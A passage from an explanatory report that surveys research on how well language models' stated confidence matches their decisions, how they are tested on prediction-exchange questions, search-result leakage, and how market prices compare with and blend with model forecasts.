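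The result also depends on how the researchers measured belief. On SimpleQA's factual questions, Llama scored −0.891 when they used token probabilities, meaning it gave up the answers it was surest of, but 0.636 when they used repeated answers, meaning it mostly defended them. Pal and colleagues accept that their methods may all fail to capture a belief the model actually uses, and that the model may have no single fixed belief. Poor measurement may not be the whole explanation, though. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between beliefs and actions in games, both for beliefs that researchers read from a model's internal activity and for those the model states.

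### Calibration and consistency

Pal and colleagues found that better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. Across eight combinations of test and confidence measure, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 and averaged 0.17. Accuracy on the task predicted consistency better, with an average correlation of 0.51.

Seven models are too few to determine whether calibration predicts consistent behaviour. With a sample of that size, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the correlations with accuracy did.

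Stated confidence had a much lower expected calibration error than token probabilities (0.127 against 0.428) but a lower average consistency (0.361 against 0.472). Repeated answers did best on both measures, with an error of 0.117 and a consistency of 0.614. These averages are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The researchers used repeated answers only when they challenged the three open models. For those models in that test, token probabilities had an average consistency of 0.41, so repeated answers were still more consistent in this fairer comparison. They also had the lower calibration error overall.

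### Newer models

The seven models are now old, and the link with accuracy suggests that stronger ones might be more consistent. In the closest thing to a repeat, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a game in which players have hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For every case, the model answered 16 prompts that asked for probabilities or decisions, including bets at stated odds. For example, a bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above 20%. The researchers chose the odds themselves, so a model could learn nothing about the event from them.

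The most capable models made decisions fairly consistent with their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder inferred one belief for each case from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. Given two cases with different decisions, the prediction ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way, but the strongest models mostly didn't.

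This suggests the gap has narrowed, but it doesn't repeat the Metaculus test. The models only accepted or refused bets, and the odds always put the threshold for accepting at a probability of 33% or less. The method also estimates a separate threshold for each kind of decision, so a model can be predictable while accepting bets at the wrong odds. Smolin and Wilder checked the thresholds separately and found that, of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed ones.

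Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' decisions reflect information missing from their stated probabilities. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for medical diagnoses and, in separate conversations, for probabilities. If a stated probability included all the information behind the decision, adding the decision to it wouldn't improve predictions of the patient's true condition. But adding it reduced prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4.

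Newer models did much worse when the decision was whether to answer a question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam. When a wrong answer loses 10 points and a right answer earns 1, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. With penalties of 10 points or more, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions and 40% of Gemini 3 Flash's were consistent with their stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

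The models kept answering when they should have abstained, as GPT-5 mini did when Zong and colleagues raised the penalty a hundredfold. Training may have made answering a default that a stated penalty can't easily change, while decisions about a patient or a bet have no such default. The consistency score can also mislead, because a model that always answers scores as consistent whenever its confidence is above the threshold. An overconfident model will therefore score better than one that reports lower confidence.

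### Closing the gap

Models may act more consistently with their beliefs when they state the belief and choose the action together. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated markets in which each model gave its price forecasts and orders in the same response. Its trades followed its forecasts closely, whereas earlier research found only a weak link in human investors. But the model may have adjusted its forecasts to suit its trades, so the agreement doesn't show which determined the other. Pal and colleagues also found that asking the open models to add a confidence to their answers made their later behaviour under challenge more consistent. The consistency score rose by 0.192 when they measured belief by repeated answers, but by only 0.009 when they used token probabilities.

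Reasoning before acting may also help models act in line with their beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model that moved through a grid to find a key and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. After the model reasoned, the value it lost by not choosing the best move given its beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The 0.467 figure is doubtful because the preferences estimated before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on new positions, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

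A program can completely close the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actions by calculating the action from the confidence. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-5-mini by applying the right threshold to its stated confidence. Under high penalties, its average score improved from −0.537 to −0.087, on a scale where the worst possible score is −1. Always abstaining would have scored zero, so the model's stated confidence was still too high.

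Using a model's forecasts to set the size of bets can increase losses when the forecasts are poor. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 58 trades from Polymarket, an exchange for contracts on future events, using an AI agent's saved forecasts. Equal stakes lost 10.7% of the money bet, while stakes proportional to the difference between the forecast and the price lost 55.5%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and the proportional stakes put more money on some of the worst forecasts.

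## Testing models on questions from a prediction exchange

Researchers can also use questions from exchanges such as Polymarket to test a model's calibration without placing bets. A model can look well calibrated on a quiz because the answers were in its training data, but it can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended. The exchange settles each question under rules it published in advance, so the researcher doesn't have to judge the answer.

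In December 2025, Nel released KalshiBench, a set of 1,531 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange under federal regulation. Nel tested five models on 300 of them, on subjects from sport to elections, all settled in October and November 2025. The events happened in 121 cases. Always forecasting 40% would therefore give a Brier score of 0.241, and always answering "no" would be right 59.7% of the time:

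| Model | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 |

Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that only Opus 4.5 beats the constant forecast. GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning and produced about two million tokens, has the worst calibration. Nel takes this as evidence that reasoning makes calibration worse.

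### Two readings of one number

Models were prompted to answer yes or no and then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that gives an event a 5% chance should therefore answer "no" and write 5. But the prompt also included an instruction that models should be correct about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident, which sounds like confidence in their own answer. A model that read it this way would answer "no" and write 95. If the event didn't happen, the model's 5% forecast was excellent and should get a Brier penalty of 0.0025, but its answer would be scored as a 95% chance of "yes", for a penalty of 0.9025.

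GPT-5.2 seems to have made this substitution almost every time. It answered "no" to 231 questions but gave only one number below 50. The published tables are also inconsistent about its answers above 90% confidence. One table lists 27.7% of them as wrong, while another lists only 33.7% as right.

The second table's "accuracy" column explains the conflict, because it shows how often the event happened rather than how often GPT-5.2 was right. Multiplying each band's accuracy by its number of answers and adding the results gives 121, which is the number of events that happened, while GPT-5.2 gave 196 right answers. Comparing the model's number with how often the event happened is correct only if that number is the probability of "yes".

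The other models followed the instruction to different degrees. The table below compares their "no" answers with their numbers below 50%. Its last two columns treat each number as confidence in the model's own answer, with numbers below 50% reversed, so that 5% becomes 95%. Nel's table of average confidence appears to do the same. The new Brier scores are approximate because they come from published averages:

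| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Average confidence minus accuracy | Recalculated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points | 0.222 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points | 0.261 |

On this reading, three of the five models beat the constant forecast, though Kimi-K2 does so only narrowly. GPT-5.2 falls just short but is no longer the worst. Its average confidence of 80.1% exceeds its accuracy by about 15 points, far less than the 39.5 points implied by its reported ECE. Its true ECE could be somewhat higher than 0.15, because overconfidence in some bands and underconfidence in others partly cancel out in an average.

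Some overconfidence probably remains. All five models were more confident than accurate, although the gap between confidence and accuracy for Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error for 300 questions. The three models that Nel describes as using extra reasoning had the widest gaps. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

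The models' raw responses would settle the question, since GPT-5.2's written reasoning should show what it meant by "no" and 95. The alternative is that it considered "yes" at least as likely as "no" on some 230 questions and answered "no" to all of them. In January 2026 Nel's public record listed only the original version, with no correction. Later work has repeated the claim of systematic overconfidence, including Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*

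### Forecasts with only one number

Li and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in their own test by asking only for a probability. They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, with no search results. On the roughly 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored about the same as the constant forecast, and one with 7 billion scored worse.

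The paper calls these questions "post-cutoff", but its table gives three of the four Claude models training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, so those models could have read about some of the outcomes. The exception is Opus 4.1, which has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score of all. Memorised outcomes therefore don't explain why the Claude models beat the constant forecast.

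Researchers can avoid relying on uncertain training cutoffs by collecting forecasts before the events happen. For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models with web search to forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches about a day before it was played. The models were underconfident, as the results they gave the highest probability happened more often than they predicted. Their ECEs ranged from 0.068 to 0.116. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the right result in 66.4% of matches, and if it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence in its picks was about 55%.

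These results don't show that newer models are generally too cautious. Favourites won slightly more often than bookmakers' odds implied, as Ding and colleagues point out, so the same forecasts might have looked well calibrated at another tournament. All four models also chose the same result in 92% of matches, so their scores are far from independent. With 104 matches, the margin of error on accuracy is about 9 percentage points.

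### How news changes a forecast

News might be expected to improve forecasts, but it can also introduce new errors. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a study first released in November 2025, tested this with 150 questions from three forecasting sites. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question was created. There were 25 questions in each subject, and these are the average accuracies of the four models:

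| Subject | Right, no news | Right, with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |

Across all subjects, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2%. GPT-5 was the only model to improve, from 62.7% to 66.0%. Each subject has only 25 questions, so a few questions could account for most of the differences in the table.

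The Brier scores are harder to use, because the study may share KalshiBench's scoring problem. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The prompt asked for "the confidence" without specifying whether it meant confidence in "yes" or in the model's answer.

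Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of error that news can cause. The clearest is what they call definition drift. When asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model without news correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme and gave "yes" a 58% chance. When given news extracts, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show (also abbreviated MATS), the model switched to "no" with 65% confidence. The models in Kale's test made a similar error when they found people who had held the right job in the wrong year.

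The paper's example of recency bias is less convincing. A model was asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, it gave "yes" a 34% chance. With news that the index was near 6,000, it raised this to 54%. The index was not above 6,050 that day, but 54% is close to even odds, so one such miss is weak evidence of bias.

The third error is giving too much weight to rumours. The paper's main text reports that headlines about possible tariffs on China above 150% changed a model's answer from "no" to "yes". But in the full responses in its appendix, the answer is "no" both times, with confidence falling from 88% to 58%. The extracts also reported that tariffs had already reached as much as 145%, which is a good reason to think a rate above 150% more likely, even though it didn't happen.

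### Search results from after the event

Waiting for events to happen takes time, so researchers often test models on past questions and limit web searches to pages from before the forecast date. Leakage occurs when information from after that date still reaches the model. Karkar and Chopra found later articles in their search results despite the date limit and removed them. Nel's prompt contained no search results, so this kind of leakage doesn't affect KalshiBench.

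El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date limits fail. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each through Google, with the limit set to the day the question opened. They repeated the search with DuckDuckGo. A language model then looked for later information in the pages. It gave the same rating as human reviewers for 76% of a sample of 134 documents:

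| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence of the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

They found four ways for later information to get through:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** A 2016 article about North Korea had a related item about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
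- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had happened by 2024.

Even the order of search results may reflect later events, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The paper also gives an example of a misdated page. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which wasn't announced until October.

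Web pages that leak the answer can make a forecaster look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues tested an open model on 93 questions from 2025 that each had at least one page revealing the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with only clean ones, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With only the pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the outcome, its score was 0.108. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because many questions have no such page and a model would usually read leaking pages alongside clean ones.

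Better filters reduce leaks but don't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a forecasting test that filters its search results. An audit of 10,000 results that passed the filter found 137 leaks, or 1.37%. At that rate, if a model read 50 results per question and leaks were spread randomly, about half of the questions would include at least one leak, though most leaks may not reveal the answer.

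A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Telling it to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is from after that date. Forecasts collected before the event, like those for the World Cup, avoid both kinds of leak.

### Unknown outcomes and unknown facts

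Even a forecasting test without leaks measures something different from hallucination. Nobody knows the result of a football match beforehand, so a forecast of 60% may be the best anyone can give. But a person's birthday is already settled, and a model has either learned it or can only guess.

Calibration on facts requires a model to distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't. On exchange questions, a model can be fairly well calibrated without this ability if its probabilities reflect how often similar events happen. A yes-or-no answer also can't contain an invented name, date or court case. And a forecast that gives an event a 60% chance isn't false if the event doesn't happen.

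Calibration can also differ greatly between kinds of question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was 0.714, so the model still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved. The models that forecast football were underconfident, and neither result could have been inferred from the other.

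The Polymarket test by Li and colleagues comes closer to comparing past facts with future events, because it used the same prompt for both. Opus 4.1 had a worse Brier score on questions settled by the end of 2024 (0.211), whose outcomes it could have read about in training, than on those settled after June 2025 (0.183). If it had remembered the earlier outcomes, it should have scored much better on them. Many of these events may have been too obscure to remember, so that the model was guessing about them much as it guessed about future events. The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

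The prompt in that test asked for a probability, so the model could express its doubt. Someone who asks an ordinary question about an obscure fact usually gets an answer without a probability, and that answer may be a confident guess. A good forecasting score is therefore little reassurance about such answers. A poor score is more informative, because if events that a model calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time, there is reason to doubt its 95% on factual questions too.

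Researchers could test this directly by asking many models for probabilities on matched yes-or-no questions about obscure past facts and future events. They could then check whether models that are better calibrated on future events are also better calibrated on facts. The same models would also need to answer the factual questions in their own words, so that researchers could see whether better-calibrated models invent fewer answers.

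## Market prices as a source of probabilities

Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket supply probabilities as well as test questions. A price of 62 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens suggests that traders, who have their own money at stake, give the event about a 62% chance.

### How trading produces a price

People on these exchanges trade with each other, not with the exchange. At a price of 62 cents, someone who believes the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 8 cents per contract by buying. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 12 cents by taking the other side. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until both sides want the same number of contracts.

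What the price means depends on how people bet. Suppose every trader uses the Kelly formula. At price m, a trader with wealth W and belief p then buys W(p − m) / (m(1 − m)) contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. The two sides balance when

m = Σ W_i p_i / Σ W_i

The price is the traders' average belief, weighted by their wealth. Traders who forecast better than the price grow richer over time, so their beliefs gain weight.

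The same beliefs can produce a different price if traders bet differently. In a market of ten traders with $100 each, three might believe an event has a 90% chance of happening and seven a 40% chance. If they follow the Kelly formula, the price is their average belief, 55 cents. If each instead stakes everything on the side that looks profitable, then at prices between 40 and 90 cents, $300 goes into Yes and $700 into No. Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and those sums buy equal numbers only at 30 cents. But below 40 cents all ten traders want Yes, so the price settles at 40 cents.

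Delayed payment and thin trading can also make prices less accurate as probabilities. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 95 cents today. If the highest bid for a contract is 40 cents and the lowest offer is 60, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening has no reason to accept either. The last trade may have been at 58 cents a week ago, before important news.

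### Long shots and favourites

Gamblers have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held the contract until the outcome was known.

If contracts at price m earn an average return r, the event happens in a share m(1 + r) of cases. The last column uses this to work out the true chance behind a price of 5 cents:

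| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more | True chance at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.35% | +0.83% | 4.0% |
| Every contract | −6.30% | +0.28% | 4.7% |
| Every group of related contracts | +4.09% | positive | 5.2% |

A 19% loss is severe for a gambler, but it means the price is off by only about one percentage point when read as a probability. The size of the bias is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for that loss includes zero. The bias reverses in the last row because the long shots that lost most were in groups with many contracts, such as an election with a contract for each candidate. In sports, bets on long shots made money by both of the first two measures.

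The bias can also change as an event approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on each day's highest temperature. Long shots were overpriced mainly when the outcome was still far off. In the last 12 hours, favourites were overpriced by a far larger margin. A simple price correction brought no significant improvement. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites a reversed bias in betting on American baseball and ice hockey, so a correction that works for one kind of event may make the probabilities for another less accurate.

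Most evidence on accuracy comes from busy markets, because researchers often exclude markets with little trading. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets were associated with prices that erred further toward 50%. Some trading may also be fake. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded purchases by accounts that dealt mostly with a few partners, a possible sign of people trading with themselves. These accounts were 17.7% of the total but made only 3.9% of purchases by value.

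A market price is not always the best forecast available. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with excellent records, called superforecasters, compared their forecasts with Polymarket's prices on 16 US Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the prices, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. The Iowa race alone accounts for about two fifths of the difference, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better in general.

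### Real money, play money and an early model

Early language models forecast far less accurately than such crowds, but a system based on GPT-4 came closer. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for news, wrote arguments for both outcomes and averaged six forecasts. They tested it on 914 questions from five sites. The crowd's forecast influenced the system's training but was not in the prompt. The researchers kept only training examples whose forecasts were close to the crowd's, and averaged the two forecasts to make the training targets.

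Without news or special training, the best model had a Brier score of 0.208. The full system reached 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. These are the results for the three largest sites:

| Site | What people stake | Crowd | System | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | No money | 0.104 | 0.134 | 0.030 |
| Polymarket | Real money | 0.127 | 0.172 | 0.045 |
| Manifold | Play money | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.019 |

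The sites asked different questions, so the crowds' scores don't show whether real money makes prices better. Each crowd's lead over the same system is a fairer comparison, and that lead was more than twice as large on Polymarket as on Manifold. But Manifold's questions may have been less predictable, which would leave less room for a lead. The Metaculus crowd also did well without staking anything.

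Halawi and colleagues judge both the crowd and the system to be well calibrated, based on plots of forecasts against outcomes. Their reported calibration errors, 0.38 and 0.42, probably measure total error rather than calibration, because they are very close to the square roots of the two Brier scores (0.386 and 0.423). Calibration errors that large would suggest that both were poorly calibrated.

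### When a blend beats both

A model that is less accurate than the price can still improve it. If a blend gives weight w to the model and 1 − w to the price, its Brier score is

w × B_model + (1 − w) × B_price − w(1 − w) × D

B_model and B_price are the two Brier scores, and D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. The last term is the gain from disagreement, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Here are two invented models, each averaged with the same prices:

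| Forecast | Event that happens | Event that doesn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 20% | 0.145 |
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 0.145 |
| Average of price and A | 65% | 35% | 0.123 |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 0.370 |
| Average of price and B | 40% | 35% | 0.241 |

Some blend beats both forecasts whenever D is larger than the gap between their scores. For model A the gap is zero and D is 0.09. For model B the gap is 0.225 and D only 0.065, so every blend is worse than the price alone. When blending does help, the best weight for the model is

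w = 1/2 − (B_model − B_price) / (2D)

Halawi and colleagues gave the crowd four times as much weight as their system, and the blend scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149. These figures imply that D is about 0.056, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 24 percentage points. The formula gives the system a weight of 23%, close to the 20% the researchers had chosen on earlier questions.

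Blending a stronger system with the market price gained a little more. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describe ten agents that search the news separately and a supervisor that resolves their disagreements. They tested the system on 322 busy markets about politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111, while a blend with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. The system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, so it wasn't just copying the price.

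On 76 easier questions, blending the system's forecasts with the market price gave a worse score than using the system alone. The system scored 0.075, the price 0.097 and the blend 0.079, where lower is better. The blend could score worse because the researchers had to estimate the weight for each question from the other 75. With the best possible weight, it would score at least as well as the system, since that weight could put 100% on the system. Also, the 0.075 came from a version of the system that had seen the price, so the blend probably counted the price twice.

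### Using the price or copying it

A model given the market price in its prompt can combine that price with its own estimate. The best test of whether the model adds anything to the price is to compare its forecast with the price it was given. Alur and colleagues did this on the same 76 questions, which come from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose outcomes are unknown when models submit their forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 1,000 regularly updated questions.

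Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, makes a similar comparison for the baseline models that ForecastBench runs itself. Its scores use a different scale, converted here to approximate Brier scores:

| Model | Without the price | With the price | Price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Alur and colleagues, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
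| Alur and colleagues, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.096 |

Every model's forecasts improved when it was given the market price. But the baseline models and the model without search made the price less accurate overall when they adjusted it, presumably because they had little information that traders lacked. The model with search was more accurate than the price even without being given it.

This last result comes from past questions, so later information could have leaked into the searches. Alur and colleagues found later information in about 1.65% of search results, and even a pessimistic correction barely changed their scores. They also ran the system on markets that were still open, without showing it the price. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the price scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show that the system beats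 the price, but it leaves little doubt that search helps.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports that several systems now match its human experts. Half of the questions in each round come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, and the prompts for these questions include the site's current price or crowd forecast. A system from Cassi AI ranks above the superforecasters on these questions, but the difference between them across all questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

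The human forecasts all date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing them with systems that keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time. The institute has announced a new round with human experts for autumn 2026.

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems, against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, with Brier scores about 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's (lower is better). The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions, and they had also seen the market prices.

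The post describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with a price from ten days later. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the one in the prompts, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would look worse than the market. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (about three quarters) did no better than the older price.

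One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The model could have copied the prices or forecast well, since a good forecaster would also stay close to a good price. A preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), found that models added almost nothing to the price across 25 ForecastBench rounds, and that newer models did no better. The preprint is unreviewed. Its conclusion fits the results of the baseline models, but fits less well with the gains that Alur and colleagues found from careful search.

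### Better calibrated than the price, but still losing money

Prophet Arena also shows models the price. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 models the same news and Kalshi prices for 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. The last column is the average amount returned for each dollar bet on the side that the model's forecast favoured:

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | Returned per dollar |
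|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5's Brier score was about the same as the market's, with a margin of error of 0.006 on each. GPT-5 had a lower expected calibration error than the market, so it may have corrected some bias in the prices. Llama 4 Scout was given the same prices and did clearly worse than it would have by repeating them.

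In a smaller test with 100 events, models that saw only the price did almost as well on average as those that also saw the news, so the price supplied most of the useful information. Several leading models did better than the price long before the outcome but worse close to it. The main results exclude forecasts made in the last three hours.

### Humans and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best ten bots as a team. A negative score means that the humans did better:

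| Tournament | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025. The latest gap is not significant (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either side could still have a modest lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

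On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, it was the first AI to win, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

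It is less clear whether these systems saw a crowd's forecast. Stewart, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Metaculus hid its crowd forecasts in the 2025 version of the cup, but found no information on whether it did the same in the bot tournaments. A bot that searches the web might also find a price for the same event on another site. These results are therefore good evidence that the systems forecast well with the resources they had, but not that they could do so without a crowd's forecast.

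### Models that trade with real money

Some companies let their models bet. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi had grown 6% since June from an initial $100,000, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays and accepts similar claims from company founders, but notes that a reported success in beating the stock market could be luck.

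A trader can make a 6% gain without any skill. Someone who puts $100,000 into a fairly priced contract at 94 cents has a 94% chance of gaining about 6% and a 6% chance of losing the whole $100,000. A trader with a real advantage of 5 cents per dollar bet at even odds would need about 1,500 independent bets before the profit was clearly distinguishable from luck.

The larger gain, from $35 to $1.94 million, is harder to attribute to luck. In a fair market, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in k chance of multiplying money by k, because the average result would otherwise be a profit. Here k is about 55,000, so if all 2.48 million accounts in the Polymarket data had tried this, at most about 45 would have succeeded by luck alone, on average. Far fewer people attempt it, so skill is a likely explanation, but the case became news because it succeeded, which weakens the evidence for skill.

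Even skilful trading doesn't require calibrated forecasts. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, its contract costs 50 cents, and a model puts the chance at 95%. A bet on Yes earns 20% on average, although the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points. To make money on average, the model only has to be right about whether the price is too low or too high. Conversely, GPT-5's forecasts in Prophet Arena were better calibrated than the prices, but its bets lost almost 6 cents per dollar.

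### Questions without a reliable price

Most questions people ask an assistant have no market. Nobody trades contracts on a stranger's birthday or on whether a court case exists. Stewart argues that a model that needs a crowd's forecast to do well is of little help where there is no crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes exchanges for covering few questions even about future events, and says that people exploit the exact wording of the settlement rules. A price can then accurately predict how a contract will settle while misleading readers about the event itself.

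A wealthy trader can also move a price on purpose. Suppose Kelly bettors have set a price of 55 cents, and a newcomer with as much money as all of them combined bets as if the chance were 95%. The price rises to 75 cents. If the true chance is 55%, the newcomer loses about 21% of its money on average, which should attract other traders to bet against it. But in a thin market, moving the price by the same amount may cost very little, and an assistant that quotes the price would repeat the manipulator's number.

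Prices may also become less independent of the models. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that a co-founder of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket. If the models' trades moved each price halfway towards their forecast, D would fall to a quarter of its value. The price might become more accurate, but there would be less disagreement for a blend to benefit from, and the price would also reflect any error the models share.

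### Markets on claims and scores without answers

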